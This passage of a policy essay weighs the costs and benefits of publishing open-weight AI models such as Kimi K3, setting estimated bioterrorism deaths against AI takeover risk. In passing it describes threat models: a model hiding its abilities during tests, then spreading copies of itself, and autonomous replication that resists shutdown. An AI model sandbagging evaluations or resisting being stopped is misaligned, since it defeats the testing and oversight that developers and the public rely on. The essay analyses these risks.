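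The first case leaves out takeover risk and counts only ordinary economic benefits. Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate of what customers could save with open models was $24.8 billion a year. Crediting all of it to one new model is far too generous, but it gives an upper bound. Publishing then has a net benefit if it causes fewer than 24,800 deaths a year with each life valued at $1 million, or fewer than 2,480 at $10 million. Greenblatt's total exceeds both limits, and so does the total from his stated inputs. The bottom row is under both limits, and the row with a tenth as many attackers is under only the higher one. Filtering alone doesn't justify release in any row that starts from 100,000. The number of capable attackers therefore determines the result in this case, and a developer can't test for it.

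The estimate also shows how much K3's missing biology tests could matter. If there was a 10% chance that K3 was the first open model over the threshold, publishing it added 10,000 expected deaths a year using Greenblatt's total, or 3,000 using his stated inputs. If GLM-5.3 was just as capable in biology, K3's release added risk only for the weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, at about 830 expected deaths a month on the higher figure. Even that outweighs anything in the hacking results, where the main finding was six more steps through an undefended network. The 10% is a made-up figure that Moonshot could have replaced with a measurement before 27 July.

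### Setting the deaths against AI takeover

Greenblatt thinks the benefits of publishing probably exceed these deaths, because he also weighs a much larger risk. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humanity at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of everyone alive. He thinks open weights lower this risk by enabling outside safety research and raising public awareness. Greater awareness may also make it harder for a group of people to stage a coup with AI. He says he hasn't fully justified his claim that the benefits exceed the deaths.

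His figures do allow a calculation of how large the gains have to be. If $D$ is the yearly toll of publishing, $f$ the share of humanity expected to die from the larger risks and $N$ the world's population, then publishing breaks even when it cuts those larger risks by the fraction

$$\delta = \frac{D}{f \times N} = \frac{100{,}000}{0.2 \times 8 \text{ billion}} = 0.00625\%$$

or one part in 16,000. With the 30,000 figure it is about one part in 53,000. If the model circulates for five years before defences catch up, the toll is 500,000 and the required cut is one part in 3,200, which is still tiny.

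The same multiplication can also count against publishing, even though the result so far seems to clearly favour it. The table shows the effect of one year's release, in expected lives, for different changes in the larger risks.

| Effect on the larger risks | Lives saved or lost through them | Deaths from bioterrorism | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% lower | 1,600,000 saved | 100,000 | 1,500,000 saved |
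| 0.00625% lower | 100,000 saved | 100,000 | None |
| No change | None | 100,000 | 100,000 lost |
| 0.00625% higher | 100,000 lost | 100,000 | 200,000 lost |
| 0.1% higher | 1,600,000 lost | 100,000 | 1,700,000 lost |

Publishing could plausibly raise the larger risks too. Greenblatt says that open weights help outsiders make AI more capable in general, though he also speculates that they might slow progress by taking revenue from the biggest companies. His readers suggested other ways publishing could raise these risks. A wave of bioterrorism might make governments worse at handling AI just when it matters, or a dangerous model might hide its abilities during its developer's tests, get published, and then spread copies of itself.

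Nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,000 in the chance of an event that has never happened, or even whether it is an increase or a decrease. The decision depends on a judgement about which effects are stronger. After that, the 100,000 deaths hardly affect the answer, because even ten times as many would need a cut of only one part in 1,600 to offset them.

The calculation is different for people who think takeover is unlikely. If expected deaths from it are 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, publishing has to cut the risk by an eighth to offset one year of the higher toll. It's hard to believe one release could do that, so for them the case depends on ordinary benefits and the number of attackers.

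The benefit of release also shrinks under the substitution test, because a developer could give vetted researchers the access they need without giving it to everyone. Greenblatt adds that release would probably not be worth its downsides if he expected people to handle the later risks reasonably well. Public awareness is harder to achieve without release, though a public demonstration would create some of it.

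His practical advice is more cautious than his arithmetic alone would support. He doesn't campaign for publishing such models, because the death toll is large and the benefits are uncertain, and he would consider it aggressive for a company to publish one on its own authority. He would be more comfortable if an impartial body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision. He also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against publication at this level, since they would be opposing a popular cause to stop something that probably helps them. But he wants them to hold companies to their announced safety policies, and he calls it unacceptable for a company to publish without testing properly for this risk.

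### Where Greenblatt expects release to become harmful

Greenblatt expects the balance to turn against open weights at any of three higher levels of capability.

One is a model that significantly speeds up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. At that rate, a year of algorithmic progress would take eight months. Publishing the model would give that speedup to every group with enough chips, and he already thinks faster general progress is probably bad.

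Another is a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning it can copy itself to new machines, obtain the resources to keep running, and adjust when people try to stop it. A developer can shut down a hosted model that starts doing this.

He is less sure about the third, a model that significantly speeds up research into new biological weapons rather than helping an amateur make a known one. He expects that DNA screening would no longer remove most of the risk at that point, and the pandemics could be deadlier than Covid-19. This raises both the 0.1% and the 30 million in his estimate.

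Like his verdict at the lower level, the first two limits depend on whether a release raises or lowers takeover risk, and they mark where he thinks the effect reverses. He might favour even very capable open models if researchers had basically solved the problem of keeping AI systems under control. He doesn't think campaigning against releases at these levels is a priority, because he guesses that large companies and governments won't want to publish such models. He admits, though, that a developer could underestimate what its model can do.

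K3's published evaluations covered hacking, office work and general ability, and they don't show how close it was to any of the three. K3 also raises another concern on Greenblatt's list, that a release could give away important methods other leading developers don't already have. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its software along with the weights, and thezvi quotes Moonshot's claim that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. Only the American companies know whether they learned anything new from this. Greenblatt gave the concern little weight in 2025 because he thought most AI companies leaked their methods anyway.
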